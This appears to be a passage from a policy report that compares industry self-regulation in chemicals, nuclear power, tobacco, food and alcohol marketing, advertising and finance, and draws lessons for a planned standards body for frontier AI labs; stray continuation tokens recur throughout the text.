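The form of the promise may also matter. In the games Balliet reviewed, face-to-face discussion had the largest effect on cooperation, and written messages had much less. Voters see labs' written statements but rarely learn what executives say to each other in private. If labs respond as the players did, a written pledge with no direct discussion behind it would do more to reassure the public than to slow a rival.

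## Chemicals and nuclear power

The volunteers in these experiments risked at most a few euros. Two hazardous American industries, chemicals and nuclear power, have regulated themselves for decades with far more at stake. Each set up a joint safety program after a disaster at one company damaged the reputation of the others, but the programs had very different rules.

### When one company's accident hurts its rivals

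A reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. In 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Outsiders could not easily judge whether other companies' plants were any safer, so they became more suspicious of all of them. Electric utilities in general lost market value after Three Mile Island, and insurers grew reluctant to cover any chemical company after Bhopal.

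In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) treat the reputation of such an industry as a commons, a shared resource that any member can damage for everyone. They quote the founding chairman of the nuclear industry's safety institute, who concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

To measure this effect, they studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. They followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each accident and compared them with what the overall market's movement predicted. An average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost the company responsible about 1.4 percent of its market value. Other companies in the same branch of the industry lost about 0.15 percent, and a further 0.83 percent if an employee died.

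A loss of 0.15 percent is small for one company, but many companies suffer it. If 100 equally valuable companies each lose that much, together they lose more than ten times as much as the company that had the accident. That company has little financial reason to count their losses when it decides how much to spend on safety, so its competitors have a reason to help or push it to be careful.

An average accident cost these bystanders about 0.3 percent before Bhopal, 1.1 percent in the five years after it, and almost nothing once the industry had started Responsible Care, its joint safety program, in 1989. The losses shrank because accidents at member companies no longer did much damage to the rest of the industry, and companies outside the program benefited as much as members did.

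Barnett and King think communication explains this. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and their trade association spent millions on advertising and helped coordinate emergency responses. Barnett and King inferred this explanation without measuring how much any company communicated, but they did test whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal and found no sign of it.

A shared reputation can therefore support either the claim that cooperation slows the AI race or the claim that it legitimizes it. Each lab has a reason to want careful rivals, but labs can also protect their shared reputation by reassuring the public without changing their conduct. We can't tell from share prices which happened in the chemical industry, because investors care about lawsuits and regulation as well as safety.

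### What members promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care when the industry was losing public support. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). To belong to the association, companies had to accept the program's ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 practices for preventing pollution, running plants safely, transporting chemicals and dealing with neighbors.

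The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but did not specify the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company choose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association.

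At first, nobody from outside checked these assessments. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time of King and Lenox's study. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox attribute this leniency partly to competition law, which often limits how far rivals may punish one another. Nash adds in *Industry Codes of Practice* that trade associations depend on their members' dues, and that a company that dislikes the rules can leave.

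According to Nash, the pressure on members increased slowly. In the early years, only a consultant hired by the association knew how individual members were doing. In 1996 the board gave members until December 1999 to implement every practice, and it began telling one of its committees which companies were behind. Some companies reportedly resigned rather than do more. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. Chief executives therefore waited more than ten years for a full comparison of their company with its rivals, and the public did not receive one.

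### More pollution, fewer accidents

Outsiders could still study the results, because individual plants have reported their releases of toxic chemicals to the US government since 1987. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports of 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

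Members did not improve faster than other companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Their evidence that the program failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than their evidence that it slowed improvement.

From 1987 to 1996, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care made cuts faster than before, while members continued at about their old rate. Comparing only the industry's totals for 1987 and 1996 would have made the program look very successful. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing outsiders' attention to companies that had not joined. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's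 progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

This comparison could be unfair to the program if companies joined because their plants were unusually hard to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem by looking for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana then enters the program too, although nothing else about it has changed.

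Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase equals nearly four years of normal progress. The estimate assumes that conditions at one plant do not affect pollution at another, so it would be inaccurate if, for example, Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana operations as well.

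In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favorable result for accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after adjusting for the kinds of company that joined, the economists estimated that the program had prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 members' plants, a 69 percent reduction.

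That figure is probably too high. It implies that without the program, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the actual rate at other companies. The estimate was also only weakly significant, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. A second method, which pairs members' plants with similar plants outside the program, found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a reduction, however, so there is a reasonable case that Responsible Care prevented some accidents.

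Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by the costs and benefits to companies of each improvement. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and raises its insurance and legal costs. Managers can make one less likely by paying more attention to safety, which the program encouraged through self-audits, signed reports and meetings where chief executives pressed one another. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment. Many of the chemicals were unregulated, so companies did not necessarily gain by releasing less of them.

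Cooperation between AI labs may produce a similar split. A lab loses customers if its model leaks their data or deletes their files, so it has its own reason to use what other labs have learned about preventing such failures. Slowing development is closer to installing pollution controls, because the lab bears the burden and much of the benefit goes to other people. If so, the labs could truthfully report fewer incidents even though their cooperation had not slowed development.

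### Who joined, and what certification changed

A scheme that gives companies credit without checking their conduct may attract those that most need protection from blame, a problem economists call adverse selection. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains the attraction as a form of insurance. After an accident, a member can argue in court that it followed accepted practice and was therefore not negligent, which is most useful to a company that expects accidents.

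The membership of Responsible Care fits the theory. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to belong if they polluted more than others in their branch of the industry, or if they worked in a dirtier branch. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so they had a reason to take part even if others contributed nothing. The program therefore gave the same label to companies trying to raise the industry's standards and to companies that may have been using their membership to hide poor performance.

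This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it first appears. The association imposed the program on existing members, so many of the dirtier ones had joined for other reasons than the label. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were not noticeably dirtier than existing members, and clean companies were not leaving. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse than they were. The figures show that membership was a poor guide to good conduct, but they are weaker evidence of why companies joined.

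King and Lenox hoped that outside verification would solve the problem. The association announced mandatory certification in 2002, launched it in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. Two later studies used data from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

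The most likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, but did not require any particular level of emissions. Nash notes that an earlier, optional review would similarly confirm that a company had a written plan for transport accidents without evaluating whether the plan worked. For AI labs too, what auditors measure may matter as much as their independence.

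Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that government rules covered 13 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. Certification may have achieved little partly because the law by then required members to do most of what they had promised. The program also did not prevent regulation for long, though nobody can say whether stricter rules would have come sooner without it.

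Membership did affect how officials enforced the rules. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety. Members received fewer planned inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. Accidents and complaints do not trigger planned inspections, so these inspections better show how officials treated members. If the program prevented accidents, some of this leniency made sense. But members had more accidents than other companies in the unadjusted figures, so inspectors may have given membership more credit than it deserved. A voluntary program can therefore weaken regulation even if it doesn't block any legislation.

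### The nuclear institute

Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, takes its title from a remark by the founding chairman. Responsible Care relied on companies to assess themselves, but INPO sends teams to inspect every plant, typically about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other operators, who can recognize a badly run reactor and whose own plants will soon be inspected too.

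INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives when they meet, but not with the public. An executive whose plant has done badly must then face peers who could all suffer from an accident there. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. When King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Every operator knew that INPO could call on the NRC, though it rarely needed to.

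Because the grades are secret, outsiders cannot check whether INPO is too lenient, and the public must rely on the NRC. But secrecy lets an operator admit a problem to inspectors without revealing it to journalists. It also prevents operators from advertising good grades, so an individual operator gets little public credit for them. The grades still put pressure on the companies that can act on them.

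According to King and Lenox, Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. American reactors became more reliable in the decades after 1979, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. It is hard to know how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners had a financial reason to keep their reactors running.

Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but they cannot do this for nuclear power because every operator joined INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their working paper that nearly all companies in concentrated industries tend to adopt such programs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to identify.

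The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is weaker evidence that INPO improved safety than it seems. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident every year and INPO did nothing to reduce it, a fleet of 100 reactors would still have about a 14 percent chance of going 20 years without one. Rees's account of how the inspections and executive meetings worked is better evidence that INPO helped, but it doesn't show how much.

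### How AI labs compare

AI labs have something in common with each industry, but they lack several of the conditions that helped INPO.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Between 130 and 191 | A few dozen | Three planning a standards body, six in the White House accord |
| Direct rivalry | Competitors that were often each other's customers | Little competition for customers | Intense competition for customers, researchers and investors |
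| Measurable outcomes | Emissions and serious accidents at each plant | Unplanned shutdowns, equipment failures and radiation doses | Test results and some incidents, with no agreed measure of danger |
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, with no expulsions | Grades shared among executives, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Undecided when the labs announced their standards body |
| State regulator | Agencies for pollution and workplace safety | A federal agency that could close a reactor | No public authority able to impose sanctions under the White House accord |

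The labs' main advantage is that there are so few of them. Their chief executives can meet in one room and would quickly notice who was missing. The small number also means that if all the leading labs join a standards body at once, researchers will have the same trouble evaluating it as they have with INPO.

The most serious difference between nuclear power and AI is rivalry. When American utilities founded INPO, most had a local monopoly and regulators set their prices. An operator did not lose customers to a competitor by teaching a neighbor a safer procedure or closing a reactor for repairs. This is close to the two-lab game with no enmity (e = 0), where neither player gains by being reckless while the other is careful. A frontier lab that delays a model may lose business to the same companies that inspect it, and those companies would learn something about its technology during inspections.

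Chemical companies were a closer match for the labs in this respect, but they faced pressure through their supply chains that the labs mostly do not. Barnett and King cite reports that large chemical companies used their buying power to make suppliers comply, and Nash describes trade associations that required suppliers and distributors to follow their codes. Frontier labs depend less on one another's products. The cloud companies that rent computers to several labs could set similar conditions, but some of them also invest in labs or build competing models.

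Labs' safety would be hard to measure even if the labs wanted it measured. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. A lab can report how often a model misbehaves in a test, but another lab may use a different test, and neither result measures how likely a catastrophe is. Incident reports are useful only if labs look equally hard for incidents. Otherwise the most careful lab may appear to have the worst record, as may have happened to the most careful chemical companies.

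A penalty also won't work if a company can escape it by leaving. Responsible Care lost members when it became more demanding, and a lab could leave a voluntary standards body in the same way. An operator that quit INPO would have alarmed its insurer and drawn the NRC's attention. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly finds that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and have someone impartial check compliance.

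The labs took their model from finance, where, as in nuclear power, a government agency oversees the private regulator. The NRC was already licensing reactors when the operators founded INPO, so they could not offer their institute as a reason to leave the industry unregulated. The AI labs can make that argument because they are building their institute while Congress is still deciding whether to legislate.

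## Tobacco, food and online advertising

American cigarette companies also set up a joint body before Congress passed any law on smoking and health. They presented it as a research program, and it became the best-documented case of joint safety work being used as cover. Self-regulation of ordinary advertising has a much better record, but codes for food, alcohol and online tracking have mostly done badly.

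### The cigarette companies' research committee

In late 1953, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, they wanted to plan a response to research linking smoking with lung cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John Hill, the firm's head, persuaded them to fund science rather than avoid it, and to use it to create doubt.

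On January 4, 1954, the tobacco industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced*, an archive copy, lists 14 companies and trade associations as sponsors and gives the intended audience as 43 million people. The companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health and promised to cooperate closely with public health officials. In the text PBS reproduces, they also pledged to fund research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" would lead it, with advice from scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business.

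Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below its own. The companies chose the scientific advisers, and none of the original advisers was known to believe that smoking caused disease. The advisory board's first chairman testified in 1960 that the committee had sponsored no studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey of scientists the committee funded, only one in six said their work concerned the link between smoking and health, although the great majority of those surveyed believed smoking caused serious disease.

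Lawsuits later revealed what the companies had known. In 1953, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the scientific literature and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Another Reynolds scientist wrote in 1962 that the company had left much of its data unpublished because it concerned cancer-causing compounds or material that could be patented. In 1972, a vice president of the industry's lobbying group described its strategy for nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

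Some of the executives may have been sincere in 1954. An industry lawyer recalled that many of them expected researchers to disprove the cancer findings. That excuse grew weaker every year, but the committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, never acknowledged in four decades that smoking had been proved to cause cancer.

Congress first required warnings on cigarette packs in 1965, banned broadcast advertising from 1971, and gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009. These steps came 11, 17 and 55 years after the Frank Statement. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* blames the industry's disinformation for "significant delays" in dealing with tobacco's harm. Nobody can say how many years of delay the committee itself caused, because the companies also lobbied, and many voters smoked or grew tobacco.

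The industry tried a more conventional kind of self-regulation in 1964. In January, the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed mandatory warnings on packs and in advertisements. In April, the companies announced an advertising code that barred appeals to people under 21. Its administrator, a former governor of New Jersey, could fine a company up to $100,000. Lorillard, one of the largest members, left in 1966. A 1965 law required a mild warning on packs but stopped the FTC and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969. The companies got federal preemption and a weaker rule than the FTC had proposed, though it is unclear how much the code helped.

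More direct evidence of motive comes from Britain. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a major British tobacco company. It shows that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements on marketing and labeling were ineffective, and promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments. Models of forestalling assume this motive, but researchers can rarely document it.

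### Advertisers who police their rivals

The same FTC threat produced a better system for advertising in general. In 1971, as government scrutiny of advertising increased, trade associations and the Council of Better Business Bureaus created the National Advertising Division (NAD) to judge whether advertisements were truthful. At first, the NAD kept its cases private unless an advertiser defied the final decision. An editor at *Advertising Age* complained in 1972 that this secrecy "shields incompetence and non-performance". The NAD began publishing its decisions in response to such criticism, according to the ABA Section of Antitrust Law's *Self-Regulation of Advertising in the United States*, a 2015 assessment by lawyers and companies that use the system.

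A typical case begins when a company pays a fee and complains that a competitor's advertisement is misleading. The advertiser must produce evidence for its claims. NAD's lawyers hear each side separately and publish a decision. If the evidence is too weak, they recommend that the advertiser change or drop the claim, but they cannot fine anyone. If a company refuses to take part or to comply, NAD refers the case to a government agency, usually the FTC, which can investigate and sue.

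BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how much the system depends on rivals. Of the 143 cases NAD closed in 2025, competitors brought 106, NAD's own monitoring produced 34, public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon all filed complaints against one another that year.

A competitor is a good watchdog because it loses sales to a false claim and knows the product well enough to test it, while a shopper who buys an inferior detergent may never find out. Companies that both bring and face complaints also have a reason to keep NAD credible. NAD does not seem to have been lenient with them. It fully cleared the advertiser in only six of the 92 cases in 2025 in which it ruled on the original claims, although companies presumably avoid paying to bring weak complaints.

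Twelve of the 143 cases, or about 8 percent, ended in a referral to government. NAD closed 19 cases without ruling on them and follows up only some of its decisions, so the other 92 percent is not an exact compliance rate. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025) says only that "a high percentage" of advertisers comply. Referrals averaged 12 a year from 2013 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, so the 2025 figure matched the earlier average.

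A referral to the FTC is a real but modest threat. The ABA Section of Antitrust Law counted 57 advertisers that NAD referred to the FTC between 2009 and 2014. Fourteen went back to NAD, and only one faced an FTC enforcement action. BBB National Programs' *FTC Stats On NAD Referrals* (2019), written by a NAD lawyer, reports that the FTC took no action on four of the 19 referrals it closed in 2017 and 2018. Nine of the advertisers changed or dropped their advertisements, four returned to NAD, and the FTC investigated the other two and left them alone. Two-thirds of the companies referred in those years had never taken part in a NAD case before, which suggests that regular participants seldom risk a referral.

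Complainants are not always satisfied. ANA's *Trust the Process* (2019), the program for an industry conference session, described growing frustration in 2018 with advertisers that refused to take part or comply.

Rivals also have little reason to challenge a practice that benefits them all. No cigarette company could gain much by proving that a competitor's brand caused cancer when its own did too. NAD monitors advertising to catch such cases, looking for industries whose members are not challenging one another and for claims that could endanger health.

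Self-regulation also carries the opposite danger, that established firms will use private rules against new competitors. Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the FTC, warned of this in a 1998 speech, *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, though he praised NAD as an effective model. The American Medical Association's ethics code, for example, restricted doctors' advertising and discouraged them from undercutting one another's fees until the FTC ruled against those restrictions in 1979. Cohere raised the same concern when it complained about dominant AI labs writing everyone's rules.

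### Food and alcohol

In 2006, large American food companies started the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative and pledged to advertise only "better-for-you" products to children. Each company defined "better-for-you" for itself. *Protecting Children From Harmful Food Marketing* found that the approved products included high-sugar cereals, some toaster pastries and drinks that were only 10 percent juice. The companies also decided that packaging, store displays and advertisements during family television shows did not count as advertising to children.

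In *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television*, outside researchers found that children aged 2 to 11 still saw more than 4,000 food advertisements in 2009. Of the member companies' advertisements they saw on children's programs, 98 percent were for products high in fat, sugar or sodium. A company could keep its promise and still advertise such products to children, much as a chemical company could satisfy Responsible Care by using less office paper.

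In 2011, four federal agencies proposed nutrition guidelines for food advertising to children. The guidelines would have been voluntary, but the food industry campaigned hard against them. That July, the industry announced its own uniform criteria. In December, Congress told the agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their guidelines before going further, and the agencies never issued a final version. The industry's criteria took effect in 2014.

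This sequence fits the forestalling model well. The companies tightened their standards when the government threatened stricter ones, and the government then dropped its version. This doesn't prove that the companies' move caused the retreat, since members of Congress were also hearing that the guidelines would eliminate jobs. Children may have gained something from the stricter industry criteria, which the initiative tightened again in 2020. But *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children* (Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris, 2023) notes that earlier research had found heavily advertised products failing independent nutrition standards.

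Alcohol companies have codes against promoting excessive drinking or appealing to minors. In a 2017 systematic review, Noel, Babor and Robaina concluded that violations were common in some media, that young people saw a great deal of alcohol marketing, and that the codes were not protecting them. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* describes a study by Noel and Babor in which 82 percent of a small sample of brands' Facebook advertisements broke at least one guideline.

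The effect of these codes on drinking is much less certain. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* examined earlier reviews and found no sound evidence on whether self-regulation of marketing affects consumption. The evidence that companies break their codes is stronger than the evidence on how much harm results.

Weak enforcement is a likely reason for the violations. *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention*, a review of policies against noncommunicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes, included 27 studies of self-regulation, nearly all about food or alcohol. Five described schemes with no monitoring or enforcement, and another five described some monitoring but no enforcement. Only seven schemes had any enforcement, and it was unused or very mild, such as a request to remove an advertisement.

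*How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations* compared the industry's arguments with published research. It found evidence against the industry's claim that companies follow their codes, and stronger evidence against its claim that self-regulation works as well as or better than formal regulation.

Readers cannot always tell which research is independent. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* examined two reports that the International Advertising Association issued in the 1980s. J. J. Boddewyn, the academic whose name was on them, did not disclose his ties to the tobacco industry in either.

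### Opting out of online tracking

Companies that track people across websites to target advertisements formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) in 1999, while the FTC was examining the practice. In 2000 the FTC called the NAI's principles a "solid self-regulatory scheme" but still asked Congress for a law, which Congress never passed. Members covered about 90 percent of the business, and the FTC argued that only legislation could bind the rest, along with new entrants and members that quit.

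When the FTC returned to the subject in 2009, a wider group of trade associations formed the Digital Advertising Alliance. Komanduri, Shay and colleagues (2011) point out in *AdChoices* that one of these associations, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, listed "fend off adverse legislation and regulation" among its core objectives.

The two programs let people opt out of seeing targeted advertisements, but not out of being tracked. Advertisers were supposed to tell people about this choice, often with a small icon labeled "AdChoices". Hernandez, Jagadeesh and Mayer (2011), in *Tracking the Trackers*, looked for the icon on 500 popular websites and found it on 62 of 627 advertisements from outside networks, or 9.9 percent. Few of the missing icons were necessarily violations, because not every advertisement was targeted and the rule was so lax that a link in a website's privacy policy could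 satisfy it.

Industry and independent findings are easier to compare directly in online advertising. The NAI reviewed 34 of its members in 2010 and reported that the "vast majority" had met their obligations. Komanduri and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University checked members' privacy policies, opt-out tools and the advertisements on 100 leading websites. They agreed that most members met some of the requirements, but found numerous violations, mostly of the rule about marking targeted advertisements. The two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact, and the NAI's report also acknowledged that some opt-out tools had failed.

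Very few people used the opt-out. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* analyzed transactions on an advertising exchange and found that only 0.23 percent of the advertisements shown to Americans went to users who had opted out. Those advertisements earned 52 percent less than comparable ones. If they would otherwise have earned the average price, the program cost the industry about 0.12 percent of its revenue on the exchange. A company that cared nothing for privacy could easily have afforded that, so joining the program revealed little about a company's intentions. Americans express strong concern about privacy in surveys, and in one study only 11 percent of participants could work out what the NAI's opt-out page was for, so low use may not mean that people didn't mind tracking.

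Europe's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018 and California's privacy law in 2020, two decades after the FTC's request to Congress. The laws did not solve the problem on their own. *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (2022) tested them with artificial users who had different interests and were opted out through the NAI's tool. Advertisers still matched their records of these users with one another's, in up to 107 instances under the European law and 190 under the Californian one. In Europe, opting out made no substantial difference to this. If nobody checks that companies comply, a legal right can evidently fail in the same way as a voluntary promise.

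### What NAD had that the others lacked

NAD's main advantage is that deceptive advertising was already illegal. NAD offers companies a quicker and cheaper way to settle disputes under a standard that the government wrote and can enforce. The food companies wrote their own standard, and the tobacco committee had no standard that it could fail to meet. NAD's record is therefore good evidence for self-regulation that supplements a law, but little evidence on whether self-regulation can replace one.

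The other advantage is that when a member breaks the rules, someone loses money and can see the violation. When an advertising network ignores a user's opt-out, no competitor is obviously worse off and the user rarely finds out. A cereal company might notice a rival advertising a sugary product during a cartoon, but it would rather stay free to do the same.

Rivalry makes it hard for AI labs to share safety work, but it should also make them more eager to report one another. A lab that exaggerates the safety of its model may take business customers from a more honest rival, which has the expertise to test the claim. The National Advertising Division (NAD) already hears such disputes about AI products. In one 2025 case, it found that a study of users' perceived productivity did not support an advertiser's claim about their actual productivity.

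A lab would have an even stronger motive to report a rival that secretly broke an agreed limit on pace, but it would be much less likely to notice, because training runs take place inside companies while advertisements are public. Labs could therefore police each other's claims about released models through complaints, but limits on unreleased models would still need inspectors. Labs would also be unlikely to complain that the standard they all shared was too low.

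### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Unlike the tobacco companies, AI labs publish warnings about their own products, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and their executives have asked for regulation. Tobacco executives were still denying in the 1990s that anyone had proved smoking caused disease. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published the failures they found within months, while the tobacco committee spent four decades without conceding that smoking causes disease.

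An AI lab, however, has less to lose by admitting a danger. A cigarette company that said its product caused cancer could expect to lose customers, but a lab's warning about its model can also advertise it. Warnings can even protect the company that gives them. Tobacco companies later argued in court that they were not responsible for smokers' illnesses because smokers had always known the risks.

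The companies chose the committee's advisers, who favored research that could not settle the main question, and the industry then cited the unsettled question as a reason to wait. None of this required anyone to deny the danger outright, so a lab could do something similar while warning about AI in general. It could, for example, fund plenty of safety research but none that might show its next model should not be built. It is therefore more useful to compare the two industries on who chooses the research questions and whether outsiders can publish answers that the companies dislike.

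An observer in 1960 would have seen a well-funded tobacco industry program with respectable scientists, and the documents that discredited it became public only decades later. The AI labs' good public record is therefore less reassuring than it appears. But some tobacco company scientists privately contradicted what their employers told the public, whereas the AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* expressed their worries openly, and several of their chief executives say much the same.

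## Finance

The labs chose FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokerage firms, as the model for their planned standards body. FINRA is much stronger than the chemical association or the National Advertising Division. It can inspect its members, fine them and put them out of business. Most of that power comes from federal law. Finance also has several well-documented failures of self-regulation and voluntary supervision.

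### How FINRA works

The U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* makes it unlawful for a firm to trade most securities unless it belongs to a registered association or trades only on an exchange of which it is a member. For most firms, the only such association is FINRA. A broker that loses its membership therefore loses its business, as the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA* points out. The United States had 3,184 registered brokerage firms in 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

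FINRA writes detailed rules on how these firms treat customers, but it must submit each proposal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it. The SEC invites public comment before approving or rejecting the rule. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulator it supervises.

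FINRA's examiners visit risky firms more often and can demand records and testimony. If they find a violation, the firm can settle or defend itself before a hearing panel. It can appeal the panel's decision within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA filed 730 disciplinary actions in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*. It ordered $75.6 million in fines and repaid profits, plus $24 million in compensation for customers. It also barred 182 people from the industry and suspended 354. It rarely expels a whole firm, with 19 expulsions from 2020 to 2024, or fewer than one firm in 800 each year.

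The threat of exclusion matters even for fines, because brokers who don't pay cannot stay in the business. In 2011, a federal appeals court ruled in *Fiero v. FINRA* that FINRA could not sue a former member to collect a $1 million fine.

### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

American traders have formed groups to regulate themselves since the 1790s. Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the 1929 crash, but let the stock exchanges keep regulating their members under SEC supervision. According to FINRA's *Our History*, the Maloney Act of 1938 extended this arrangement to dealers who traded outside the exchanges. Their new body, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered with the SEC in 1939.

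At first, dealers could legally stay out of the NASD, but members could trade with one another at wholesale prices while outsiders had to pay retail. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* calls this "government-sanctioned cartelization". Congress made membership compulsory for most firms only in 1983. An AI body could likewise attract members by offering a commercial advantage before any law required them to join, but that advantage would strengthen Cohere's complaint about a cartel.

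The government originally planned to stay in the background. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said it would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to the Cato Institute, the SEC gradually became more active, especially after Congress expanded the agency's authority in 1975 in response to weaknesses in self-regulation. In 2007, the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

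The courts may reduce FINRA's independence further. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) reports that the court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that expulsion without government review was unconstitutional. The Cato Institute argues that a private AI regulator with little supervision could use public power without answering to the public, but that close supervision would bring back the delays self-regulation is supposed to avoid.

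### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers on the NASDAQ stock market, which the NASD ran, quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Each dealer posted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it, and kept the difference, called the spread. Competition between dealers should have made spreads narrow.

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. If every quote is a multiple of a quarter, the spread is at least 25 cents. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares at those quotes would lose at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

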